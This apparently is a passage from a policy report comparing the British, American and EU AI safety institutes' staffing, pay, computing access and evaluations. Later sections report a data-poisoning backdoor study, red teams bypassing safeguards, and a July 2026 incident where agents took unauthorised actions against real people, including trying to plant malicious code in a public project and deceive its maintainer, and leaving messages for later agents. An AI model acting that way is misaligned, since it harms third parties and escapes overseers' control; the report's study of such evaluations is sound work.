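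Comparing AISI with CAISI is more informative because their salary ceilings are so close. CAISI's much smaller staff probably has causes other than pay, most obviously its budget and political instability. If anything, CAISI's nationality rule makes the effect of pay look larger than it is. Better evidence would be the share of candidates who decline an offer from each institute, their reasons, and how long they waited.

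### Politics and the removal of Collin Burns

American staff had reason to worry about their jobs well before 2026. The Biden administration had started a government-wide drive to recruit AI specialists, hiring 250 by October 2024 and planning to hire more than 500 between September 2024 and September 2025, according to Lawfare. In February 2025, the Trump administration prepared to dismiss 497 of NIST's probationary employees, or about one in seven of its total staff, which Fortune (2025) put at about 3,400. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) predicted that the cuts would gut the institute that later became CAISI. New federal employees start on probation, when the government can dismiss them most easily, and nearly everyone at the year-old institute was new. The institute survived, but a researcher with a choice of employers would have noticed how easily its staff could lose their jobs.

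In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. The White House had him removed after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials asked Burns to resign once the White House realised where he had worked.

The Commerce Department gave a milder account. It chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The accounts of the timing are compatible, since someone can start work before the paperwork is complete. They differ more on the reason, and the department had an obvious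 interest in not giving one. Burns's time at Anthropic was publicly known, so the case also suggests that the department and the White House had not talked to each other properly before the appointment. Reuters reported that a White House official later cited coordination problems with the department as a reason to move CAISI's leaders closer to the White House.

CAISI had found a candidate with the experience it needed who was willing to work for a federal salary, but it lost him within a week for reasons unrelated to pay. The loss may also make it harder to fill other posts. According to Petropoulos and Reddel, the British and American institutes in their early days both treated recruits from frontier developers as a measure of success. After April 2026, Anthropic employees considering a job at CAISI had to ask whether their Anthropic experience would count against them, and people at other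 companies could wonder which developer would fall out of favour next.

Fall resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which also mentions other departures but doesn't say how many. In June, the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, which removes another reason to join because researchers build their reputations on published work.

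Transformer suggests that a law giving CAISI a permanent role could make it easier to recruit. Such a law would not have protected Burns, though, because a president's staff can usually find a way to remove an official they don't want.

### People who chose an institute anyway

Many AISI employees turned down far better offers. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old who leads the red team, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. He told the New York Times that developers fix the weaknesses his team reports. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Leung said she was kept up at night by how slowly governments move compared with the technology.

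Hogarth, who sold his Anthropic shares after he joined, said it "wasn't a trivial decision" because he had a mortgage. He said he did it because he believed "in the importance of getting the technology right" and in a role for government. Others described the work as a "tour of duty".

The other two institutes have made similar hires. Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, joined the American institute soon after it was founded and was still its head of AI safety in July 2026, despite the turmoil among his superiors. The AI Office's safety unit hired Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, as its first employee, and also recruited Simon Möller from Google.

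These people show that a government can hire some excellent staff without matching developers' pay, but not how many it can hire. Reporters interview people who accepted the job, and rarely those who declined it or left after a year. Some recruits may also have savings or shares from earlier jobs, which makes a salary of £145,000 easier to accept. An institute that needs twenty such people can look for the most committed in the field, but one that needs two hundred will have to hire people who care more about pay.

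An institute can also lose the conditions behind these reasons. Davies's answer depends on developers giving his team access and acting on its findings. If they stopped, AISI would find it harder to keep him, even at the same salary.

### Turnover and the size of the team

None of the three institutes appears to publish a turnover rate or an average length of service for its technical staff. Virkkunen's answer to Parliament gave headcounts but not departures. Britain's annual staff survey covers whether civil servants intend to leave, but AISI is a small part of its department, so the department's result is a poor guide to AISI's engineers. American personnel statistics have the same problem, because CAISI is a tiny part of NIST.

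The known moves are too few to show a pattern, but some people who left one government institute joined another. At least two moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025, and Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic, but she was a policy official, not an engineer.

Even without turnover data, simple arithmetic shows how much the length of stay matters. For a team whose size is constant,

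team size = yearly hires × average stay.

A team of 100 needs 50 hires a year if people stay two years on average, and 25 if they stay four. If a recruit spends the first six months learning the job, 75 percent of staff time is productive with a two-year stay and 87.5 percent with a four-year stay.

Slow hiring makes this worse. Suppose each departure leaves a post empty for *v* years, people stay *T* years, and learning takes half a year. The productive share of all posts is then

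(*T* − 0.5) ÷ (*T* + *v*).

| Average stay | Hires a year to keep 100 people | Productive share of paid time | Productive people per 100 posts, six months to refill | Productive people per 100 posts, three months to refill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50 | 75% | 60 | 67 |
| 4 years | 25 | 87.5% | 78 | 82 |
| 6 years | 17 | 92% | 85 | 88 |

If staff stay two years and posts take six months to refill, halving the refill time adds 7 productive people per 100 posts, and doubling the stay adds 18. Improving retention therefore helps more than speeding up recruitment here, although the institutes complain mostly about recruitment.

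The rule also limits how much a retention raise is worth. If higher pay doubled the average stay from two years to four, an institute could raise every salary by about 17 percent (0.875 ÷ 0.75), or about £16,000 on a £95,000 salary, and still pay the same for each productive year. Savings on recruitment would justify somewhat more, but a raise of that size closes little of the gap with a developer, so it might not double the stay. Letting staff who want to stay remain after their contracts end would cost much less.

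To grow the AI Office's safety unit from 38 people to 160 in four years, the Commission would have to hire about 30 people a year if nobody left. If a quarter of the staff left each year, it would have to hire about 54 a year, more than the unit employs now. The contract agents who joined in 2024 will also reach their six-year limit in 2030, the open letter's target year for completing the team.

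Average tenure doesn't show which staff leave. If ten people who write tests stay for six years and the only virologist leaves after one, the average is still over five years, but the institute can no longer judge its biology results.

### Evidence from financial regulators

Bank supervisors have faced the same problem for decades, because the companies they oversee pay much more for the same skills. Economists have studied that pay gap in more detail than anyone has studied the one at AI institutes.

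*The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Philip Bond and Vincent Glode, 2014) models how people of different ability choose between banking and regulation. Regulators try to catch bankers who misbehave. They accept lower pay because the job also gives them something besides money, such as a sense of public service or useful training. In the model, bankers end up more skilled than regulators on average, and their pay depends more on performance. When banking booms, banks offer more and draw the best people out of regulation, so misbehaviour increases. In a version with several career stages, young regulators learn on the job and the best of them move to banks in mid-career.

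If AI works the same way, institutes will have the most trouble keeping good people when developers are growing fastest, which is also when there is the most to test. This prediction depends on the assumptions of Bond and Glode's model, and they did not measure actual regulators. People whose sense of public service grows as the technology becomes more dangerous would behave differently than the model predicts.

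In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used a large collection of public CVs to trace moves between American bank regulators and private employers. More regulators left for the private sector during booms, as Bond and Glode's model predicts. Regulators' stays also became shorter over time, especially among the better educated.

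Lucca and colleagues then compared these moves with enforcement in different states. Both arrivals and departures rose when enforcement was intense. If regulators were going easy on banks in return for jobs, departures should have risen when enforcement was weak. The result instead fits the idea that people join to learn complicated rules and that banks later pay for the knowledge. It does not rule out favours in individual cases, and public CVs probably overrepresent job seekers.

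Raising regulators' pay has a less certain effect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, lost about a third of its staff between 1998 and 2000, according to the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit body. A law signed in January 2002 allowed the SEC to pay as much as the better-paid banking agencies. But turnover among its lawyers, accountants and examiners had already fallen from 15 percent in 2000 to 9 percent in 2001, as the stock market fell and private employers hired less. Comparing only the years before and after the raise would therefore attribute some of the downturn's effect to the raise.

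Congress regarded annual staff turnover of 15 percent as a crisis. When staff numbers are steady, that rate corresponds to an average stay of almost seven years. AISI's early contracts lasted 12 to 24 months, which implied turnover of at least 50 percent a year unless the institute renewed them.

*Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (Kalmenovitz, 2021) examines how pay affects the work of staff who stay. It combines salary and case records for SEC enforcement lawyers from 2002 to 2017, and uses a reform of the pay scale to separate the effect of pay from that of ability. Lawyers who stood to gain more from a promotion took part in more enforcement. This result concerns the pay increases between grades, not the general level of pay, so it does not show that a higher ceiling would improve an institute's work. But it is relevant to AISI's top engineers, who have no pay step above £145,000 unless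 they move into leadership.

The comparison with finance has limits. American financial agencies have thousands of permanent staff and can train beginners over many years, while an AI institute needs experts who can test a model this month. There are enough banks that a supervisor can usually find work at one he or she has never examined. An AI evaluator who wants a job at the frontier has only a handful of possible employers and may have tested models from all of them. The banking studies also cover several booms and downturns, whereas the institutes have existed only during a boom. A downturn in AI might bring the institutes many good applicants, if governments had not already cut their budgets.

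## Government supercomputers and the institutes' access to them

Governments can buy chips more easily than they can hire engineers to use them. Britain, the United States and the EU all pay for large public supercomputers, most of them for scientists, start-ups or the military. An AI institute benefits from such a machine only if it gets time on it, and only for work that needs hardware outside the developer's control, which much of its testing does not need.

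### Isambard-AI in Bristol

Britain's most powerful supercomputer, Isambard-AI, sits in a few prefabricated containers on a science park outside Bristol. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) reports that the University of Bristol first proposed a machine with 3,000 chips. The government then asked for the largest one that the site's 5 megawatts could power, and the suppliers fitted in 5,448 chips. Each is an Nvidia GH200, which joins an H100 AI chip to an ordinary processor.

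Isambard-AI cost the government £225 million, according to Olson's *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (2026). Its builders expected the total, including electricity and staff, to exceed £300 million over five to six years. If every chip ran all the time, the machine would supply about 48 million chip-hours a year at a little over £1 each (about $1.50). That is the bottom of the price range Epoch AI used for rented chips in its GPT-4.5 estimate, so the machine is good value as long as its chips are kept in use.

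The builders hoped to have the whole system in service by the end of 2024. It launched in July 2025 and took its first real users that August, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Though late, this was still fast for a machine of this kind, which normally takes three to five years. The system ranked 11th in the world in November 2025 and 15th a year later, as Salmon notes in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (2026).

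The government gives Isambard-AI's power as 21 AI exaFLOPS, or 21 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is almost 4 × 10¹⁵ per chip, about four times what an engineer planning a training run would assume. The official figure counts operations on 8-bit numbers and appears to include a shortcut that skips zeros. Engineers usually assume 16-bit numbers without the shortcut, which gives about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, or about 5.4 exaFLOPS for the whole machine. Comparing the official figure with a developer's cluster measured the usual way would therefore overstate Isambard-AI's relative power about fourfold.

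The machine is free to use. A committee of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding body, decides who gets time on it. According to Olson, about three quarters of the time goes to academic research and a quarter to companies. Applicants can get up to 10,000 chip-hours through the simplest route and up to 1.4 million for large scientific projects, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. More than 90 percent of the capacity is in use. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports about 1,000 projects in the first year and more requests in every call for applications than the machine could meet.

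AISI has had its own place in this system from the start. Slides from an April 2024 workshop at STFC (2024), a research council within UKRI, list the AI Safety Institute separately from the ordinary allocation schemes. The University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* confirms that AISI uses the machine to study the risks of advanced AI, but there seems to be no public figure for how much it uses. Olson's two fractions add up to the whole machine, leaving nothing for AISI. They may cover only the time the committee allocates, or include AISI's work under academic research.

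### What "priority access" is worth

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing through the AI Research Resource, the national scheme that includes Isambard-AI and a smaller site in Cambridge, and the "exascale" programme for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Most of the £1.5 billion is for machines that AISI cannot use yet. Salmon puts the first stage of the AI Research Resource at £250 million, a sixth of AISI's figure. The Labour government and its Conservative predecessor long disputed whether anyone had set aside the money for the Edinburgh machine.

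DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guarantees AISI a dedicated share of the AI Research Resource, which AISI can divide among its projects as it chooses. This guarantee matters more than the billions in funding, because an institute with 30 days to test a model cannot wait for a UKRI committee to rank its application. However, the roadmap does not give the size of the share, and the government's Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British start-ups, also has a dedicated share of the same machines.

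Whatever AISI's share is, its annual value is far below £1.5 billion. The table prices Isambard-AI's time at $2 a chip-hour, a mid-range commercial rent:

| Share of Isambard-AI | Chips, on average | Chip-hours a year | Rental value a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 0.5 million | $1.0m |
| 5% | 272 | 2.4 million | $4.8m |
| 10% | 545 | 4.8 million | $9.5m |
| 25% | 1,362 | 11.9 million | $24m |

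A tenth of the machine would therefore be worth almost as much as CAISI's whole appropriation. This is generous support, but even a quarter of the machine would add only about £18 million a year to a cash budget of £66 million.

AISI also shares some of its supercomputer time with outside researchers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a paper on training methods from the non-profit Geodesic Research, credits AISI with giving the team access to Isambard-AI. AISI can support outside research this way without spending its cash or hiring anyone.

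### The British expansion so far

DSIT plans to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold, from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS, by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. Spending rises gradually and should pass £300 million in 2029, so much of the new capacity will probably arrive close to 2030. The roadmap separately sets aside up to £750 million for the Edinburgh machine, due in 2027, which will run traditional scientific simulations as well as AI.

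By April 2026, nine months after the roadmap, the number of chips in Bristol and Cambridge had not changed, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In January the government had announced the first addition, a £36 million upgrade with new AMD chips that would make the Cambridge site six times as powerful by spring (DSIT's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*). The official page for the *AI Research Resource* (2026) still listed the old Cambridge machine, Dawn, in mid-July, when officials added a call for access to cloud computing. The current version lists a machine called Zenith, and UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* invites applications for it. Zenith is presumably the £36 million upgrade, in which case it opened some months late.

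The university also wants to build a bigger machine opposite Isambard-AI. Olson reports that the university has secured access to ten times as much electricity but still needs the money. At Isambard-AI's present power per chip, those 50 megawatts would run about 54,000 chips. Newer chips draw more power but also perform more computation.

Adding machines may not shorten queues. London Economics, a consultancy that evaluated the programme for the government, found that there was enough capacity for users in the early period but saw signs that demand was starting to reach the limit, according to Salmon. Technopolis, another consultancy, expects British demand for AI computing to grow from 33–40 billion chip-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031, roughly a thirtyfold rise, compared with a twentyfold expansion of public supply.

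The totals in that forecast look much too high. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15 percent of today's demand. On its totals, that share would be at least 5 billion chip-hours a year, a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply. The growth rate may still be about right. If so, other users will wait longer, which will make AISI's guaranteed share more valuable and give them more reason to object to it.

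### American machines and CAISI

The US government owns much larger machines than Isambard-AI. El Capitan, at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, has about 44,500 AMD chips and draws about 30 megawatts. The laboratory uses it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, so it is of little use to a civilian testing centre. Two other Energy Department machines, Frontier in Tennessee and Aurora near Chicago, are open to ordinary scientists, who get most of their computing time through yearly competitions. The laboratories' directors also keep some time in reserve, which they can give out faster. In October 2025 the department announced that it would work with private companies to build a system with 100,000 Nvidia chips near Chicago.

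CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so it has to ask for any of this. In November 2024 its predecessor set up a taskforce on national-security testing with several other agencies, including the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories. The taskforce gives CAISI access to people who understand nuclear risks, but it doesn't give CAISI an allocation of computing time or a guaranteed share like AISI's.

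Unlike the British programme with a similar name, the National AI Research Resource pools computing, data and software from federal agencies and more than 25 companies and distributes them to researchers and students. It has supported more than 800 projects since January 2024, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. The National Science Foundation set up an operations centre for it in September 2026, but Congress has not yet made the programme permanent. It was designed for people who cannot otherwise afford AI computing, and would not easily suit a government testing centre that has to protect secrets.

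CAISI's most practical option is probably to rent from a commercial cloud. At $2 a chip-hour, an eight-chip server costs about $140,000 a year, or 1.4 percent of a $10 million budget. A thousand chips for a year would cost $17.5 million, more than CAISI has even with its loan, so it can afford to rent a few chips year-round or many for a few days. Federal security rules narrow its choice of cloud services and may raise the price.

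The administration asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure for the Pentagon in fiscal 2027, MeriTalk reports. That is 4,600 times CAISI's appropriation. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion a gigawatt, it would build and equip about 1.2 gigawatts of capacity, about 240 times Isambard-AI's power supply.

None of that money would automatically give CAISI computing time. The Pentagon wants the infrastructure for defence, and CAISI would need an agreement with it, the right clearances and a place in the queue. The money is also only a request, part of a $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass separately from the regular defence budget. The House Appropriations Committee called that strategy "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate committee moved almost $69 billion of the package into its regular bill, for purposes including missile defence, autonomous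 systems and munitions, but MeriTalk does not mention the AI infrastructure among the priorities moved.

A government can therefore own a great deal of computing power while its AI institute has access to almost none of it. AISI is in a better position than CAISI, even though Britain owns far less computing power than the United States, because ministers gave AISI a written promise of a share.

### European machines and the AI Office

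The EU shares its supercomputers with its member states through a joint body called EuroHPC. The largest is JUPITER, which opened in Jülich, Germany, in September 2025. It has about 24,000 GH200 chips, the same type as Isambard-AI, and draws about 16 megawatts. Others include LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. The EU and the host countries divide the computing time roughly according to what each paid, and researchers and companies apply to use the EU's share. Britain is a member of EuroHPC, so British researchers can use some of its machines.

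EuroHPC had selected 19 "AI factories" by October 2025. These are mostly supercomputing centres with added AI hardware, training and advice, and they mainly serve start-ups, smaller companies and scientists. The Commission also wants to use public and private money to build several "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, for training very large models.

All of this is for building AI in Europe, while the AI Office's safety unit has to check it. The AI Act lets the Office demand access to a model, but its provisions on evaluation do not reserve computing time for the Office. The Commission has strong influence in EuroHPC, whose rules allow special access for strategic European projects, so it could probably arrange time for the Office without new legislation. It could also buy cloud services or have a contractor provide the computing along with the tests. A written guarantee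 like AISI's would still be worth having, because an official who needs 200 chips next week would not first have to persuade a governing board.

### One training run on a public machine

The gap with developers looks widest when the task is to train a frontier model. The time a run takes is

time = FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation).

For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times the size assumed above for GPT-4o, Isambard-AI would need

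5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁸ seconds,

or 7.3 years. The machine would reach the end of its planned life before it finished, and about 1,000 other projects would have to stop. With a tenth of the machine, AISI would need 73 years.

| Computing | Chips | Power | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | under 5 MW | 7.3 years |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | about 16 MW | 20 months |
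| El Capitan | about 44,500 | about 30 MW | 11 months |
| Tennessee data centre used by Anthropic | more than 220,000 | about 200 MW (calculated) | about 2 months |
| All of OpenAI's computing, end of 2025 | equal to 1.7 million H100s | 1.9 GW | 9 days |

The times assume 40 percent utilisation for every system and about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. Anthropic's figure comes from Olson, who reports that the company uses the site under an agreement with SpaceX. The power figure for that site assumes the same electricity use per chip as Isambard-AI. OpenAI's row is only a measure of size, since its chips are spread over many sites and are used much of the time to serve customers.

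Anthropic's Tennessee site alone has 40 times as many chips as Isambard-AI, and the company also uses other sites. The British expansion would cut the 7.3-year training time to a little over four months if all 420 exaFLOPS were used for that one model. However, that capacity will not exist until 2030, and developers' training runs will probably be much larger by then. Isambard-AI could train a model the size of GPT-4o in about three and a half months.

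The seven-year figure would be a serious problem for a government that wanted its own rival to GPT or Claude, but AISI does not need to train frontier models to test them.

### Which work needs the institute's own hardware

Closed-weight models run on their developers' machines, so another ten thousand chips in Bristol would not improve AISI's tests of Claude. Nor would the chips let AISI keep testing if it lost access, because Anthropic keeps the weights. The American export controls on two of Anthropic's models were brief, Olson notes, but longer ones without an exception for allied governments could stop AISI from testing those models.

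Open-weight models need hardware to run, but not a whole supercomputer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A GH200 chip has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so 11 chips can just hold the model. Sixteen chips, or 0.3 percent of those in Isambard-AI, leave spare memory for running it.

Running an evaluation quickly takes more chips than fitting the model in memory. The example evaluation above had 2,000 attempts of 40 million tokens each, or 80 billion tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the evaluation comes to 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, or about 11,000 chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation. That would take a month on 16 chips or three days on 160. The software can also save earlier work and reuse it at each step, which would reduce these times a lot.

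Renting 11,000 chip-hours at $2 each costs $22,000, which even CAISI can afford. Public machines can be cheaper still for the user. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* claims that the company Doubleword runs models on Isambard-AI for 90 to 95 percent less than other leading providers. But taxpayers bought those chips, so some of the saving is probably a subsidy.

#### Fine-tuning and the study of internals

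Testers fine-tune an open-weight model, or train it a little further, to find out how easily someone could remove its safeguards or teach it a dangerous skill. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Training the same trillion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of new material would take 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 42 chip-hours. Memory is harder to provide, because retraining every parameter takes around 16 bytes per parameter, which would fill about 170 chips. Many testers instead train a small add-on and leave the original parameters unchanged, which needs little more memory than running the model.

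Some researchers study a model's internals by recording the values it computes between question and answer and looking for patterns that correspond to, say, deception. They need storage, and either the model's weights or a developer willing to share the recordings. If each of a model's 80 layers produces 8,192 two-byte values per token, a billion tokens produce about 1.3 petabytes. Isambard-AI has almost 25 petabytes for all its users. Computing those values takes only about 140 chip-hours, so researchers often store the values from a few layers and recompute the rest as needed.

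#### Training small models from scratch

Some alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their designers intend, requires training a model from scratch. AISI used Isambard-AI with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, to study how an attacker could give a model a hidden weakness, known as a backdoor, by planting poisoned text in its training data. The team found that about 250 documents were enough for a wide range of model sizes, although most people had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more.

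The University of Bristol's summary of the study omits how much computing the study used. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on about 260 billion tokens. That would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 14,000 chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation, which the whole of Isambard-AI could complete in under three hours. The team also trained models of other sizes and with different amounts of poisoned data, so the full study may well have used more than 100,000 chip-hours.

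Geodesic Research tested whether stories about dangerous AI make a model more dangerous by training models on text that portrayed AI positively or negatively. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding positive text reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 percent. The models had about 7 billion parameters, so training one on 500 billion tokens would have taken about 15,000 chip-hours. The paper leaves open whether the method also prevents more sophisticated misbehaviour, which may only appear in much larger models.

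Neither team could have done this work through the model access that developers ordinarily sell, because customers cannot change a model's original training data. This is the best argument for AISI's share of Isambard-AI. Developers could run similar experiments, and Anthropic helped with one of them, but a company might hesitate to publish a result that made its training data look unsafe.

| Work | Machine | Rough computing |
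|---|---|---|
| Test a closed-weight model | the developer's | almost none for the institute |
| Test a trillion-parameter open-weight model | rented or public | 11,000 chip-hours |
| Fine-tune the same model on 100 million tokens | rented or public | about 42 chip-hours |
| Compute its internal values for a billion tokens | rented or public | about 140 chip-hours |
| Train a 13-billion-parameter model once | rented or public | 14,000 chip-hours |
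| Train a frontier model | the developer's | about 350 million chip-hours |

One percent of Isambard-AI supplies almost half a million chip-hours a year, enough for several of the institute's jobs in this table. Researchers can do useful work with much less. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* offers safety researchers free time on 80 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Together, these are about as fast as 25 of Isambard-AI's chips.

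AISI could easily use a larger share. Safety methods that work on a model with 7 billion parameters may fail on one with 700 billion, and experiments at the larger size would take a large part of the machine.

### Hosting a developer's weights

An institute would need public hardware for closed-weight models if developers let it keep a copy of the weights. It could then test without the developer seeing its queries, remove the safeguards itself, study the model's internals and be certain that the version stayed the same throughout. This would take a modest number of chips but very good security. A thief could run a stolen copy anywhere, without the developer's safeguards, and the developer would lose exclusive use of a model it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

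Isambard-AI has more than 4,000 users, so it is poorly suited to holding such a copy. Its builders did plan for state-sponsored hackers and industrial espionage, and *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (2026) describes closed-off environments on the machine for sensitive work. These could suit medical records or an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, but a developer with a trillion-dollar valuation would probably want a separate building that only a few approved people could enter.

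A separate cluster need not be very expensive. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, 64 chips like those in Bristol would cost a little over $2 million to house and equip, about 2.5 percent of AISI's annual budget. Guards, staff with security clearances and protection against electronic eavesdropping could easily cost more than the chips. The American national laboratories already have secure buildings and staff who are used to protecting weapons secrets, so the United States could start sooner if the Energy Department wanted to host CAISI's work.

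Most developers would rather give testers access to the weights than hand over a copy. An institute's staff could work in a locked room at the company, on machines that the company cannot monitor, or use chips that keep data encrypted while they process it. Either way, the testers have to trust that the company set up the room or the chips properly. In Europe, the AI Office might one day have to choose between such access and a copy of the weights, because the AI Act lets it request technical access beyond an ordinary customer connection. If it demanded a copy, it would need a secure place to store it, but the AI factories are meant to give access to as many companies and researchers as possible.

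## What the institutes have delivered and what they needed from developers

AISI repeatedly told developers a good deal about their own models in 2026, despite the gaps in budget, pay and compute. CAISI also tested frontier models, but the administration stopped it from publishing the results. The AI Office has begun with requests for documents. AISI and CAISI rely on developers for early access to models, which raises the question of how independent their findings are.

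### AISI's simulated network

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to the New York Times article in The Indian Express. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, which is quick for a government body. Its report gives no start date for the tests, so they may have taken longer than six days.

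The main test used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). AISI also has a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

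| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Average steps, out of 32 | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | 16 | no |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 | no |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not stated | no |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not stated | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts can show that a model is able to complete the attack, since one success proves it, but they are too few to compare models precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as three successes versus six more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, is better evidence that it had improved.

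Money probably did not limit the number of attempts. Each attempt used up to 100 million tokens, which would cost $100 at the $1 per million assumed in the example evaluation above. Mythos Preview may well have cost much more, but even at twenty times that price, a hundred attempts would cost $200,000, about 0.2 percent of AISI's annual budget. The time available, or the amount of usage Anthropic allowed, seems more likely to have been the limit.

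The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. But the model was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so its score is a minimum.

AISI shows some signs of the shortages described at the beginning, such as missing human comparisons. It also uses a larger set of shorter cyber tasks to estimate the length of task that models can complete reliably. It timed human experts on just over a third of these tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

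AISI can therefore tell that models are improving quickly, but it can no longer measure how good the best ones are at these tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the two newest models were well above even that trend. Longer tasks with proper human comparisons would help, and AISI could buy them if it had more money.

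### Findings that developers used and findings they disliked

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable each credit AISI with finding several weaknesses but list none found by CAISI, according to Transformer. These reports are better evidence than AISI's own account of its achievements, because a developer has little reason to invent a flaw in its own model. But developers decide what to publish, so the lists may be incomplete, and CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately.

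The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The New York Times reported that AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and that its red team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot.

Some of AISI's findings are less welcome to developers. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, OpenAI claims that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor and better at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, AISI published simulations, listed in its *Updates on AISI's work*, in which Astra attacked the software supply chain without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on.) Both claims can be true, since the two organisations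 tested different situations, but anyone who read only OpenAI's report would have had a more reassuring picture. AISI published its result 25 days after OpenAI began the release, too late to influence a customer's first decision about the model.

#### The July incident

AISI has also made serious mistakes. In July 2026 it tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

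AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of noticing the problem. But the behaviour had started three days earlier. AISI had no system for watching these tests live, and discovered the behaviour only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It also admitted setting up some tasks wrongly, so that agents believed they could not succeed within the rules.

All 17 of Mythos 5's actions came from nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. That figure is not a reliable estimate of the model's usual rate of misbehaviour, because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so the ordinary margin of error does not apply.

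AISI says the incident happened because it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A richer institute could easily have made the same mistake. The incident could still be an argument for a larger budget, since better monitoring takes money and engineers' time, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which have vastly more of both, reported similar incidents at about the same time.

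### CAISI's assessments and the halt to publication

When it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI worked with AISI to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published the results in November and December 2024. Under the Trump administration, CAISI focused more on foreign models, as its new mandate requires. In September 2025 it published an assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security.

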